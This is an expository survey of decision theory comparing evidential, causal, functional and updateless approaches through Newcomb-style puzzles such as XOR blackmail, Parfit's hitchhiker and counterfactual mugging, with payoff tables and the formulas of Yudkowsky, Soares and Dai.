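The 77% figure also depends on the agent being a typical member of her group. Suppose evidential agents are spread across the two groups like everyone else, and all of them take one box because of their theory. The predictor does not ask about decision theory, so she fills the box for 20% + 80% × 13.9%, or about 31%, of them. They average about $311,000 and would have averaged $1,000 more with both boxes. An evidential agent who knew this would take both. Neal recognises the general problem, and counts a case as a genuine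 Newcomb problem only if nothing the agent knows about herself changes her estimate of the predictor's accuracy. He finds that this condition can hold, at least approximately, when she knows little about the groups. With predictors of this kind, then, evidential decision theory favours one box only while the agent lacks such knowledge, which supports Neal's conclusion.

Neal also discusses an experiment that Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky published in 1992. They told 40 people that a computer program had predicted their choice from their earlier answers. Box A held 20 points. Supposedly, 92% of those who took only box B had found 250 points in it, compared with 17% of those who took both. By these figures, taking only box B yields 230 points on average, and taking both yields 62.5. Of the participants, 65% took only box B. The program did not exist, and the stakes were only about a dollar.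 Ahmed suggests that the participants thought the program had detected their initial inclinations. If so, an evidential agent who knew her own inclination would have taken both boxes, and the experiment was not a real Newcomb problem. Neal sees little reason to think that they believed this.

Neal treats near-perfect accuracy differently because he thinks it would require the predictor to simulate the person's thoughts. If the simulation is conscious, the person cannot tell whether she is the real participant or the simulated one, whose choice determines what goes into the box. He concludes that both theories then recommend taking only one box.

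### Paying for good news

Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein devised a problem in 2015 that avoids the tickle defence. A homeowner hears a rumour that termites have done $1,000,000 of damage to her house. A perfect predictor, known to be honest, finds out whether the rumour is true. He sends her a letter if and only if exactly one of these is true: the house has termites, or she will pay him $1,000 on receiving the letter. The problem is called XOR blackmail, after the logical operation "exclusive or".

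The letter arrives. If she pays, the house must be sound, so she loses only $1,000. If she refuses, the house must have termites, and she loses $1,000,000. Conditioning on her act makes paying look $999,000 better, so an evidential agent pays. But paying does nothing about termites. Suppose that 1% of houses have them:

| | House is sound (99%) | House has termites (1%) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
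| Agent who would pay | Letter arrives, loses $1,000 | No letter, loses $1,000,000 | $10,990 |
| Agent who would refuse | No letter, loses nothing | Letter arrives, loses $1,000,000 | $10,000 |

An agent who would pay has termites as often as one who would refuse, but loses $990 more on average. Knowing her own desires doesn't help her, because the letter links the termites to her action rather than her desires. Yudkowsky and Soares add that ratification doesn't help either, since she pays even if she knows that she will. A causal agent refuses because her act cannot affect the termites.

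Lewis accused evidential decision theory of commending the ostrich as rational. Ahmed replied, as Isaacs and Levinstein report, that a theory deserves this charge if it recommends manipulating one's beliefs directly, for example by taking a pill that makes everything seem wonderful. Evidential decision theory does not recommend the pill. This reply can be extended to the homeowner, who does not deceive herself, because once she has paid she correctly believes that her house is sound. An evidentialist can also say that she has to choose after reading the letter, and that people who pay after reading one are far better off than those who do not.

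That comparison is accurate, but it makes paying look better than it is, because payers get the letter only when their houses are sound. The evidential agent would agree if someone asked her before the post arrived. At that point she would pay up to $990 to bind herself to refuse, which shows that she cannot rely on her later self to follow her own plan. An agent who conditions on a whole policy before the letter comes would refuse without binding herself.

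Isaacs and Levinstein offer a case with no predictor. Captors secretly toss a fair coin. They will free John if it lands heads and torture him if it lands tails. In each of two rounds, he sees a light that is either red or green. The light is red with probability 90% if the coin landed tails and 10% if it landed heads. Whenever he sees red, he can pay $1 to make the light red in any later round, however the coin landed. The captors erase his memory after each round. John now sees red, and he is certain that he will choose the same way every time he sees red.

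If he does not pay, he thinks torture is 90% likely. If he pays, he may also have paid in an earlier round, in which case the light he sees is rigged and gives him no evidence about the coin. Paying therefore lowers his estimate. The size of the reduction depends on how he should reason about which round he is in, and on one view it is zero. Isaacs and Levinstein avoid this dispute by making the light bright in one round and dim in the other, so that no two experiences are exactly alike. His probability of torture is then 86.7% if he pays and 90% if he doesn't. An evidential agent who dreads torture pays the dollar for this lower probability, although the captors torture people who pay just as often as people who don't.

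The tickle defence fails here too, because John's evidence about the other round comes from what he actually chooses. Isaacs and Levinstein concede that a ratification test would probably stop him paying, but they distrust such tests because they sometimes rule out every option. They also distinguish his payment from that of an agent in Newcomb's problem who pays $1 to avoid seeing inside box B. She would take both boxes if she saw the contents, so she pays to prevent a later choice that she now thinks is worse, whereas John's payment doesn't prevent any later choice. Evidentialists often defend one-boxing by pointing out that one-boxers end up richer, but the same reasoning counts against them here, because paying leaves John poorer. The case is strong evidence against the theory as Jeffrey's formula states it, but weaker evidence against one-boxing, since John, like the homeowner, would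 choose not to pay if he evaluated his whole policy in advance.

### Leaving things alone, and acts of probability zero

Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, objects to evidential decision theory's reasoning, not its advice. In his example, a woman owns a computer that usually works and knows nothing about repairing it. She reasons that leaving it alone won't change how likely it is to work and that meddling will make this less likely, so she should leave it alone. Vassend argues that an evidential agent cannot hold both premises. Suppose the computer has a 90% chance of working if she leaves it alone and 50% if she meddles, and she thinks there is a 20% chance she will meddle. Her overall probability that it works is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 82%. Conditional on her leaving it alone, the probability rises to 90%, so by the evidential measure doing nothing makes a difference.

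The general reason is that the overall probability is an average of the probabilities given each act, so if one of these equals the average, the others cannot all be below it. A causal agent avoids the problem because she models doing nothing as no intervention, which leaves her original probabilities unchanged. An evidential agent still leaves the computer alone, since 90% is more than 50%, and she can say that the 82% includes the risk of her own meddling. Vassend replies that a theory should also capture why an act is best. If evidentialists may choose their probabilities by any reasoning they like, including causal reasoning, he sees no real difference between the theories. His argument therefore matters most to those who want to remove causation from practical reasoning altogether, and much less to those who only want to rank acts by conditioning.

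Vassend's proof also needs the agent to give meddling some probability. If she is certain that she will leave the computer alone, the average is just the 90%, and both premises can be true. But then evaluating meddling requires conditioning on an act of probability zero, and P(o | a) is undefined there because its usual definition divides by P(a). Spohn pointed out in 1977 that this makes an evidential agent's choice depend on what she already expects to do. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of an agent who can take $1 or $100 and is certain that she will take $1. The formula gives no value for taking $100, so she takes $1. Vassend treats conditional probabilities as basic instead of defining them by division, but this approach needs some other reason to give them sensible values.

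Evidentialists usually reply that nobody should be completely certain what she will do, since a cosmic ray might strike her brain and change her choice. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this creates another problem, because the agent's expectation about her choice can then confirm itself. Suppose an agent choosing between $1 and $100 almost always takes $1, and would take $100 only if a ray had hit her, in which case she would need a $1,000 hospital check-up. Conditional on taking $100, she expects to lose $900, so she takes $1. If she had instead expected to take $100, taking $1 would have been the sign of a ray, worth −$999, so she would have taken $100. An evidentialist can reasonably say that someone who prefers $100 to $1 has no reason to expect to take $1, but that restricts her starting beliefs and is not part of the rule for choosing.

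## How timeless and functional decision theory choose the output of an algorithm

Evidential decision theory, without the tickle defence, favours taking one box and not smoking, while causal decision theory favours taking both boxes and smoking. Gibbard and Harper thought that a rational agent had to accept one of these pairs, because in both problems the main outcome depends on something she cannot affect. Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, replied that even a causal agent treats the two problems differently if she can bind herself early enough. Before the predictor examines her, she would commit to taking one box, because the commitment would cause the predictor to fill that box, but she would not commit to giving up smoking, because that would not affect the lesion. Yudkowsky wanted a rule by which an agent takes one box and smokes without having to bind herself.

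### A node for the result of a computation

Yudkowsky had used the calculators on Mars and Venus to argue that a causal graph needs a node for the result of a computation. In 2010 he quantified the error that results from leaving this node out. In his example, an observer has inspected two calculators that are about to multiply 678 by 987, and she knows only that the product is either 669,186 or 669,168, each with a probability of 50%. If her graph contains only physical states, she must give a 25% probability to the first calculator showing 669,186 while the second shows 669,168, and nobody would bet at those odds. If the graph also has a node for the product, with an arrow to each display, the displays can differ only if a calculator fails.

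The observer can learn the value of this node only from a process that carries out the multiplication, such as a third calculator or her own work with pencil and paper. The node represents her ignorance of what follows from facts she already has. Yudkowsky does not claim that the product exists somewhere and acts on the calculators.

The agent then puts her own decision into the graph in the same way. In Yudkowsky's example, Andy's mind runs on a computer. Experimenters copy him at 7 a.m., give the copy Newcomb's problem, and fill box B if the copy takes one box. Andy makes his own choice at 8 a.m. In the graph, the result of his decision computation has one arrow to his act and another to the copy's act, which has an arrow to the box. Andy chooses by intervening on the result. His state at 7 a.m. also influences both acts, but he conditions on it first. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision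 Theory* explains that nothing else upstream then carries information about the result, so he loses no information by cutting the result off from its causes.

The predictor doesn't need an exact copy of Andy's reasoning. When a teacher told the young Gauss to add the numbers from 1 to 100, Gauss got 5,050 without adding them one by one, and a predictor may find a similar shortcut. If the shortcut provably gives the same result as Andy's reasoning, the same node can represent both.

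Yudkowsky and Soares use the term subjunctive dependence for the relation between systems that compute the same function. For example, if two working calculators are adding 6288 and 1048 and one shows 7336, an observer can be fairly sure that the other does too. Yudkowsky and Soares treat causal dependence as a special case of subjunctive dependence. A scribe who copies down what a calculator shows depends on it both causally and subjunctively, because she would have written a different number if it had shown one.

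### The functional rule

Functional decision theory turns this idea into a formula:

- FDT(P, G, x) = the action a that maximises E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

The symbols have these meanings:

- P is the agent's probability distribution. It covers the results of computations as well as physical facts, so it includes a variable for 6288 + 1048, with most of the probability on 7336.
- G is a graph of what depends on what, including what depends on the result of a computation.
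- x is what the agent has observed.
- a is one of the actions open to her.
- V is the utility of the outcome, and E is its expected value.

FDT(P, G, x) appears twice in the equation. On the left, it is the action the agent takes. Inside do(...), it is a variable in her model that stands for the unknown output of the calculation she is doing. Her model therefore has to refer to itself, which a theorem of the logician Stephen Kleene shows is possible. This doesn't cause an infinite regress, because she needs only the variable, not its value.

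A causal agent maximises E(V | do(act = a), x) instead. She intervenes on her physical act and conditions on her observations x, whereas a functional agent uses x only to pick which node to intervene on. In the three problems below, the agent observes nothing relevant before she chooses, so the only difference that matters is which node she intervenes on.

### Newcomb's problem and the twin

The functional agent's graph for Newcomb's problem has two branches:

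- output of her decision function → act → payoff
- output of her decision function → prediction → contents of box B → payoff

If she sets the output to "one box", her act changes to match, and so does the prediction, with 99% reliability. Box B is then full with probability 99%, and the average payoff is $990,000. If she sets the output to "both boxes", the probability of a full box falls to 1% and the average payoff is $11,000. An evidential agent calculates the same figures. A causal agent intervenes on the act, which is downstream of the output, so the intervention changes the payoff but not the prediction or the contents of box B.

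Once the functional agent has settled on one box, she is 99% sure that box B is full, but she still has no reason to switch to two boxes for the extra $1,000. To evaluate switching, she has to set her algorithm's output again, and the prediction changes with it. Yudkowsky and Soares reject the dominance argument for the same reason. They compare changing the act while holding the prediction fixed to imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the true sum stays 7336. They add that every way of supposing an act has its own version of dominance, so dominance can't settle which theory is right. This weakens the two-boxer's main argument, but it doesn't show that the functional way of supposing is better.

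Yudkowsky also argues that a timeless agent's suppositions are accurate forecasts. Imagine that the predictor has filled box B for 63 of the last 100 players, and that a third button takes both boxes and stakes $100 on box B being full, for a return of $500. A causal agent who puts the chance of a full box at 63% thinks the bet is worth 0.63 × $500 − $100 = $215. But the predictor is right 99% of the time, so if she takes both boxes, box B has only a 1% chance of being full, and the bet is worth 0.01 × $500 − $100 = −$95. Yudkowsky concedes that she can avoid this mistake if she knows her decision in advance. A causal agent who deliberates as Joyce recommends does know it, because she becomes confident of taking both boxes before she acts on her calculation. The argument therefore counts only against agents who act on their first estimate.

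In the twin prisoner's dilemma, arrows run from the algorithm's output to the agent's act and her twin's act. If she sets the output to "cooperate", both cooperate and she gets $1,000,000. If she sets it to "defect", both defect and she gets $1,000.

The logical node matters more in the twin problem than in Newcomb's problem. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) uses graphs in which each variable has an extra parent for the rule governing it. For an act, this parent is the agent's decision rule. In the paper's graph of Newcomb's problem, the decision rule has an ordinary physical effect on how the predictor makes her prediction. An agent who intervened on her rule instead of her act would therefore take one box even if the graph had no logical nodes.

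When twins run on the same source code, an intervention on the rule can mean changing what the code physically produces in the agent's own machine, or changing what it produces wherever it runs. The agent defects under the first reading, because the twin's rule stays as it was, and cooperates under the second, because the twin's rule changes too. On this analysis, functional decision theory makes two separate changes to causal decision theory. The agent chooses a rule instead of an act, and she uses a logical notion of causation instead of a physical one. The first change is enough for Newcomb's problem, so someone can take one box without accepting the second.

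### Why the lesion does not move

In the smoking lesion problem, the lesion makes people love smoking. A functional agent's desires are part of what she calculates with, so an agent who loves smoking and one who doesn't are computing different functions. Yudkowsky and Soares put both functions in the graph. One belongs to people who value smoking at $1,000 and the other to people who value it at −$1:

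- lesion → cancer → payoff
- lesion → which function controls the act → act → payoff
- output of each function → act, if that function is in control

The agent is computing the smoking-lover's function, but the problem requires that she cannot tell. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance she has the lesion and is sure that the other function's output is "refrain". If she sets the output of the smoking-lover's function to "smoke", her act changes in the cases where she has the lesion. No arrow runs from the output to the lesion or the cancer, so their probabilities stay the same. Smoking is worth 0.5 × $11,000 + 0.5 × $990,000 = $500,500, and refraining is worth 0.5 × $10,000 + 0.5 × $990,000 = $500,000, so she smokes.

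Yudkowsky explains the missing arrow with a similar problem about chewing gum. A gene makes people chew gum and also gives them fatal throat abscesses, although gum itself protects against the abscesses. Among people with the gene, 89% of those who chew gum die, compared with 99% of those who don't. He supposes that all carriers of the gene decide by one computation and everyone else by another. The gene determines which computation a person carries out, but not its result. If a carrier supposes that her computation results in "don't chew", she must suppose that every other carrier abstains too. Abstaining would then no longer be a sign of lacking the gene, and more carriers would die. An evidential agent who imagines that she alone abstains is supposing that one computation has two different results. In Yudkowsky's view, two-boxers make the same mistake about the predictor.

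A functional agent therefore treats a predictor who bases predictions on a gene the same way she treats the lesion, however accurate the predictor is. She would take both boxes when facing Neal's predictors, who use facts such as birthplace and education, unless their statistics came from people who reason as she does.

### Imperfect predictors, partial twins and the source of the graph

An imperfect predictor weakens subjunctive dependence without removing it. Suppose there is a chance s that the predictor works out the result of the agent's function, and that otherwise he fills the box with a fixed probability c. The two options are worth:

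- one box: s × $1,000,000 + (1 − s) × c × $1,000,000
- both boxes: (1 − s) × c × $1,000,000 + $1,000

The terms with c cancel, so the agent takes one box whenever s is above 0.001. If c is one half, this threshold corresponds to a predictor accuracy of 50.05%, the same cutoff that readers of *Scientific American* worked out. But those readers counted all of the predictor's accuracy, while a functional agent counts only the part that comes from modelling her reasoning.

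The same calculation works for a twin who may or may not be computing the same function as the agent. With the usual payoffs, cooperating is better than defecting if the chance that he is exceeds 0.1%. If defecting added $400,000 instead of $1,000, the chance would have to exceed 40%.

It is harder to say where such a chance comes from, because two people may share only some steps of their reasoning, and whether they compute the same function depends on how finely one describes it. Yudkowsky considers a copy of Andy in a room with blue walls, when the real Andy's walls are green. Strictly, the two have different inputs, but Yudkowsky still expects them to choose alike because neither has any reason to let the colour affect his choice. This expectation is sensible but unproven, and it gives less guidance about two strangers who merely have similar views.

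Yudkowsky represents an imperfect prediction by an arrow from the agent's computation to the prediction, with some probability of error. The arrow points this way because changing the computation would change the prediction, but changing the prediction would not change what the agent does. He admits that this solution is somewhat ad hoc, because causal graphs represent mathematical uncertainty poorly. The first statement in a chain of proofs already settles the last, whereas knowing the first link in a chain of uncertain causes still leaves the last one uncertain.

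Yudkowsky and Soares wanted an operation that takes any mathematical statement and works out what else would be different if it were true. They did not know how to define one, so their theory requires the graph as an input. Pearl showed how to infer causal structure from observation and experiment, but nobody has done the same for subjunctive dependence, and they call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. MacDermott and colleagues describe how an agent could in principle estimate the probabilities that causal decision theory requires, by finding similar agents, assigning them acts at random in a way no predictor could foresee, and recording what they received. But no experiment can make a fixed function return a different output, and people disagree about whether it even makes sense to suppose that it does.

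Yudkowsky's defence in 2009 was that causal theorists are no better off, because they also take the causal structure from the story. That is true of the standard puzzles, but in a new case people may disagree about whether a predictor is modelling the agent or only reading signs. The functional rule gives different advice depending on the answer, so the decision to draw an arrow from the agent's algorithm to the prediction already determines the advice.

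### From the 2010 theory to the 2017 theory

Yudkowsky stated his 2010 rule only in words, putting off the formal version because he wanted to add steps related to Jeffrey's idea of ratifiability. The 2017 formula contains no such steps, and Yudkowsky and Soares consider it an advantage that their agents don't need them.

The two theories also differ in how they treat observations. According to LessWrong's wiki page *Timeless Decision Theory* (2025), a timeless agent first updates on what she has seen, then considers the consequences of her output only in the situations that remain possible. The page calls this the theory's fundamental mistake and describes the 2017 theory as neutral about it. But the published formula does not condition on the observation x, and MacDermott and colleagues include this feature in their definition of functional decision theory. Yudkowsky and Soares say in footnotes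 that they would prefer the agent to choose a whole policy. These differences can matter when the agent learns something before she chooses, as in Parfit's hitchhiker, where a traveller decides whether to pay her rescuer once she is safe.

Both versions keep the intervention on a logical node, and Wei Dai objected to this. According to the wiki page, Yudkowsky and Soares hoped their paper would also cover his updateless theory and invited him to be a co-author. He declined because he meant his theory to be closer to evidential decision theory, whereas their paper presented the new theory as causal decision theory with a broader notion of causation. Yudkowsky and Soares mention a possible evidential version, in which the agent would condition on her function's output instead of intervening on it. They did not adopt it because they had no definition of probabilities conditional on a false mathematical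 statement.

### Spohn's causal argument for one box

Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, argues for one-boxing without using logical nodes. He had defended two-boxing since 1976, and he still thinks an agent should ignore merely evidential correlations. But he now adds a node for the agent's decision situation, meaning the beliefs and desires that lead her to an intention, and calls a graph with such a node a reflexive decision graph.

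Eells had used a similar graph, in which an unknown factor influences both the prediction and the decision situation. An agent who knows her own decision situation then learns nothing about the prediction from her act, so she takes both boxes. Spohn removes the unknown factor and makes the decision situation itself the common cause:

- decision situation → act → payoff
- decision situation → prediction → contents of box B → payoff

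To find out what the agent should do, Spohn reduces this to an ordinary graph by deleting the decision situation. The act and the prediction are still correlated, so he has to connect them with an arrow. Normally the arrow would run forward in time, from the prediction to the act, and an intervention on the act would delete it. Spohn runs it from the act to the prediction, so it survives the intervention and the agent takes one box. He calls it a "shadow arrow" that stands for a common cause, not for backward causation. He justifies its direction by saying that the causal structure is the same whether a side effect of the decision comes before or after the act. His result depends on this step, and a two-boxer can reply that the order matters because the prediction is already settled when the agent acts.

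Spohn thinks his argument is more convincing for the toxin puzzle, which Gregory Kavka published in 1983. A scientist offers someone $10,000 if, by midnight, she intends to drink a toxin at noon the next day that would make her sick for a few hours. A brain scan checks her intention, and the reward doesn't depend on whether she drinks. If she leaves the decision until noon, she will have no reason to drink, and because she can foresee this, she cannot form the intention. But if she decides before midnight to drink and refuses to reconsider, her decision causes both the scan result and the drinking, and the money outweighs the sickness.

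In Newcomb's problem, the agent may not hear about the boxes until she is standing in front of them, which seems too late for her decision to influence the prediction. Spohn replies that she may have been committed to taking one box all along, just as people believe there are no polar bears in Africa without having thought about it. He concedes that this may be the weak part of his account. Functional decision theory does not need such a commitment, because the result of a computation does not depend on when it is run, and a predictor can work it out before the agent starts to deliberate.

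The two approaches also differ in problems without a predictor. Both favour smoking if a gene causes both the desire to smoke and cancer. But Spohn describes a variant in which the desire causes cancer, and he thinks a rational person in that case would neither smoke nor want to. An agent following functional decision theory would smoke, because her desire is an input to her decision function and changing the output would not remove it. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, the players have separate decision situations and neither situation causes the other, so Spohn's graph does not by itself give them a reason to cooperate.

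## How updateless decision theory chooses a policy before using the evidence

The theories also disagree when the agent learns something relevant before she chooses, which does not happen in Newcomb's problem. In an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a driver offers a traveller stranded in the desert a lift to town if she will pay him when they arrive. He cannot make her pay, but he is good at telling whether she would. In the version Yudkowsky and Soares use, the fare is $1,000, dying is as bad for her as losing $1,000,000, and the driver is right about her 99% of the time.

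Once she reaches town, she is safe whether or not she pays. A causal agent therefore keeps her money. So does an evidential agent, since she already knows that the driver rescued her and paying would give her no further news about it. But the driver can foresee this:

| | Driver reads her correctly (99%) | Driver misreads her (1%) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traveller who would pay | Rescued, loses $1,000 | Left behind, loses $1,000,000 | $10,990 |
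| Traveller who would refuse | Left behind, loses $1,000,000 | Rescued, loses nothing | $990,000 |

In the desert, before the driver has read her, either agent would pay up to $979,010 to bind herself to pay the driver, but once in town she no longer wants to pay. This is dynamic inconsistency, in which an agent later wants to depart from the plan she judged best earlier, although nothing has happened that the plan did not allow for. Her desires are the same in both places, but she changes her mind in town because she now conditions on having been rescued.

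Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, blame this kind of inconsistency on bad planning, in which the agent wrongly predicts her own later actions. Their remedy is to calculate recursively, so that she evaluates each step using the choices she will really make afterwards. Planning this way makes the traveller consistent, but it doesn't get her out of the desert. She correctly predicts that she will refuse to pay and expects the driver to leave her behind, which he usually does.

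An updateless agent pays even if she never bound herself to do so. When she reaches town, she works out which response to being there looks best from her prior, the beliefs she held before she learned that she was safe, and gives that response.

### Dai's first algorithm

*Towards a New Decision Theory* describes the procedure for an AI with source code S:

1. The AI has a list of world-programs, P₁, P₂ and so on, each of which might be the universe it is in. It also has a utility function over the ways these programs could run.
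2. It receives an input X, a string that contains all its memories and sensory data.
3. For each possible output Y, it supposes that S returns Y on input X and works out how every world-program would then run, including those that call an equivalent of S instead.
4. It returns the output with the highest expected utility across all the programs.

McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the quantity in the last step as a formula:

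- EU_X(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) · U(E)

Here E is a list of complete execution histories, one for each program, and U(E) is its utility. M(X, Y, E) is the probability that the programs would run as E describes if the algorithm returned Y on X. Dai called M the AI's "mathematical intuition". It has the same role as conditioning in evidential decision theory and intervention in causal decision theory. Dai left open how M works and how to translate preferences about the physical world into preferences about programs.

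If the AI's preferences about one program don't depend on what happens in another, they reduce to a probability for each program and a utility for each way it could run. Those probabilities are the AI's prior, and where it should get them is a separate problem. The AI uses the input X only to identify which output of S it is choosing, and never to update the prior.

### Counterfactual mugging

According to the *Timeline of decision theory*, Nesov introduced the best-known test of this feature in March 2009. A trustworthy predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, he gives her $10,000, provided he predicts that she would have paid on heads. The coin has landed heads, and the predictor explains the rules to her and asks for the $100.

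Dai wrote the problem as a short program that starts the AI with $100. In the heads run, the program calls S on the input "heads" and subtracts $100 if the output is to pay. In the tails run, it calls the predictor's procedure, which forecasts what S would return on "heads", and adds $10,000 if the forecast is that S would pay. With a perfect predictor, the final balances are:

| Output of S on "heads" | Heads | Tails | Average |
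|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | $0 | $10,100 | $5,050 |
| Refuse | $100 | $100 | $100 |

The AI receives the input "heads" but still counts both runs, because its output on that input affects both. It therefore pays. Dai noted that the predictor only needs to be accurate enough. If the predictor is right with probability q whatever the AI would do, paying is better when q is above 0.505.

An agent who updates on the coin compares only the two payoffs under heads, so she refuses to pay. An agent following the 2010 version of timeless decision theory also refuses if she updates first. An evidential agent would have agreed to pay if asked before the toss, and so would a causal agent, as long as the predictor had not yet examined her.

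The traveller who pays her driver has been rescued, whereas the agent who pays in counterfactual mugging knows she gets nothing, because all the gain is in a case that did not happen. Someone who thinks a plan has to benefit the person who carries it out can therefore consistently pay the driver and refuse the predictor. Whether it is rational to follow a plan at a known loss depends on whether average winnings are the right test. Arbital's *Updateless decision theories* names Nesov as co-inventor of the updateless approach.

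### When the same rule behaves like Bayesian updating

An updateless agent still uses evidence in everyday matters. Dai's example is an urn with five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the AI states a probability that the next ball is red. Its score is the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour drawn, so a prediction of 50% always scores −1. The input to S is the list of colours drawn so far.

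Suppose the first two balls are red. Of the 252 equally likely orders of colours, 56 begin with two reds. In the other 196, the program never calls S on the input "red, red", so the AI's output on this input doesn't affect them. Of the 56, 21 have a red ball next, so the best prediction is 21/56, or 3/8. A Bayesian who updated on the first two draws would give the same figure, since three of the eight remaining balls are red.

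The best policy is to always state the proportion of red among the remaining balls. This policy gives each of the 252 orders the same probability, so its total score is about −7.98 whatever the order. An AI that answered 50% every time, as if it had seen nothing, would score −10.

Updateless and updating agents therefore agree when an output on an input matters only in the worlds where the agent receives that input. Counterfactual mugging does not meet this condition because what the predictor does in the tails run depends on what S would return on "heads".

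### From choosing an output to choosing a policy

In February 2010, Dai published a correction to his theory. He imagined that someone copies an agent and numbers the copies 1 and 2. Each learns its number and chooses option A or B without communicating. If they choose differently, each gets $10; otherwise they get nothing. Dai (2002), in *SSA and game theory*, had already traced one of his own mistakes to forgetting that copies of one person, even with the same preferences, are separate decision-makers whose choices interact.

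Copy 1 can easily see that it should differ from copy 2, but the first algorithm only compares outputs for the input "1". A and B look equally good if its mathematical intuition treats the other copy's choice as a coin toss, and equally bad if it expects the copies to choose alike. If the code breaks this tie alphabetically, both copies choose A and get nothing. An intuition that was already certain that copy 2 would choose B would solve the problem, but nothing in the algorithm explains why the AI should have that intuition.

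The corrected version, which Dai called UDT1.1, evaluates whole policies. In McAllister's notation, f is a mapping from every possible input to an output, and the algorithm finds the f with the highest value of:

- EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E)

The agent then looks up its actual input in the best mapping and returns the output it finds there. In the copying problem there are four mappings. The two that give both numbers the same letter earn nothing, and the other two each earn $20 in total. A fixed rule for breaking ties picks one of these, say A for copy 1 and B for copy 2. Both copies run the same calculation before looking at their numbers, so they pick the same mapping, and they act differently because their numbers differ.

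The problem is more vivid with more agents. *FDT and the sacrificial volunteer's dilemma* (loops, LessWrong, November 2026) describes a thousand identical agents who cannot communicate or randomise. Each decides whether to pay $1 to volunteer. If anyone volunteers, everyone who didn't gets $1,000,000, and the volunteers get nothing. If all the agents have the same observations, they all make the same choice. They would lose $1 each by volunteering and nothing by declining, so they decline.

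Now each agent learns a serial number from 1 to 1,000. Causal and evidential agents still don't volunteer. The author thinks the same is probably true of functional agents who choose only the output for their own number. Functional agents who choose a whole policy find a thousand equally good ones, each with a single volunteer, and all break the tie in the same way. One agent loses $1 and the other 999 get $1 million each, for an average of about $999,000. If they could randomise but had no numbers, their best policy would be to volunteer with a probability of about 0.7% each, for an average of about $992,000.

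This coordination fails if the agents break ties differently. An agent who already knows her number and that the rule picks it would also not choose to adopt the theory. loops compares her to someone facing counterfactual mugging after the coin has landed. She pays because of what she would have gained under another number.

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) gives a general argument that choosing policies beats conditioning on observations. An agent that chooses policies can pick one that matches what an updating agent would do, but an updating agent cannot always imitate the best policy. The argument is correct if "beats" means doing better on average as judged from the prior, a measure an updating agent stops using once she has learned something. Choosing policies also takes a lot of computation. An AI that sees ten binary signals and then picks one of two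 actions has 1,024 possible inputs and 2¹⁰²⁴ policies, a number with 309 digits.

### Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes

In Drescher's variant of Newcomb's problem, the agent can see whether box B is full before she chooses. The right policy depends on exactly what the predictor forecasts. MacDermott and colleagues use a predictor who fills box B if and only if he expects the agent to take only box B on seeing it full. Another predictor might fill it if and only if he expects her to take only box B on seeing it empty. With 99% accuracy, the four possible policies have these average payoffs:

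| If box B is full | If box B is empty | Predictor imagines her seeing a full box | Predictor imagines her seeing an empty box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take box B only | Take both | $990,010 | $10,990 |
| Take box B only | Take box B only | $990,000 | $990,000 |
| Take both | Take both | $11,000 | $11,000 |
| Take both | Take box B only | $10,010 | $990,990 |

With the first predictor, an updateless agent who sees a million dollars in box B takes only that box and leaves the $1,000. With the second, she takes both boxes when she sees the million. In the rare case where the predictor has mistakenly left box B empty, she takes only that box and gets nothing. Causal and evidential agents take both boxes whatever they see, and average $11,000 with either predictor.

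A third version, in which the predictor simply forecasts whether she will take one box, is not well defined. Suppose her policy is to take both boxes if box B is full and only box B if it is empty. She then does the opposite of whatever he predicts, so he cannot be 99% accurate. MacDermott and colleagues point out that a graph of this version contains a loop, because the prediction and the decision depend on each other. They avoid the loop by making accurate predictions depend on the agent's decision rule instead of her decision. A forecast of how she would respond to one particular observation is a prediction of this kind.

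In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objects to how the theory treats an agent who is looking at a million dollars. She supposes that if she two-boxed, the predictor would have foreseen it and left the box empty, so she concludes that two-boxing would probably earn her $1,000, even though she can see the million. An updateless agent can reply that she is comparing policies, not predicting what is in front of her. This answers the charge that she has false beliefs, but it doesn't explain why she should care about the policy once she has seen the money.

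### Ignoring evidence and counting correlations are separate choices

An agent can count the correlation between her choice and a prediction and still update on what she sees. She can also refuse to update while counting only physical effects. MacDermott and colleagues separate the two questions. One is whether she conditions on her act, intervenes on it physically, or intervenes on it logically, wherever the same code runs. The other is whether she evaluates acts given her observations or evaluates decision rules without using her observations. This gives six theories:

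| | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential, updating (EDT) | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| Causal, updating (CDT) | Two boxes | Two boxes | Defect |
| Functional, updating | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| Evidential, updateless | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Causal, updateless | One box | One box | Defect |
| Functional, updateless (FDT) | One box | One box | Cooperate |

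The updateless causal agent intervenes physically on her decision rule. This is enough to solve both versions of Newcomb's problem, but not to make her cooperate with a twin. The twins observe nothing before they choose, so refusing to update on observations cannot help her cooperate.

Soares and Fallenstein describe a blackmail case in which the same agent fails. A researcher who has copied an AI's original source code threatens to release a virus that would cost the AI $150 million unless it pays him $100 million. He releases the virus only if he is confident that the AI will pay. A policy of refusing would keep the AI safe. But the copy is already physically separate from the AI, so an updateless causal AI concludes that it cannot influence his forecast, and it pays.

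Choosing a rule instead of an act is not enough to make an agent updateless. If she has seen that box B is full and holds this fixed, the rule of taking both boxes is worth $1,001,000 and the rule of taking one is worth $1,000,000. MacDermott and colleagues therefore require her both to choose a rule and to stop conditioning on her observations. Everitt and colleagues offer two ways to extend evidential decision theory to a series of choices, with the agent conditioning on either her next action or her whole policy. She also conditions on what has happened so far in both versions, so even the policy version is an updating theory.

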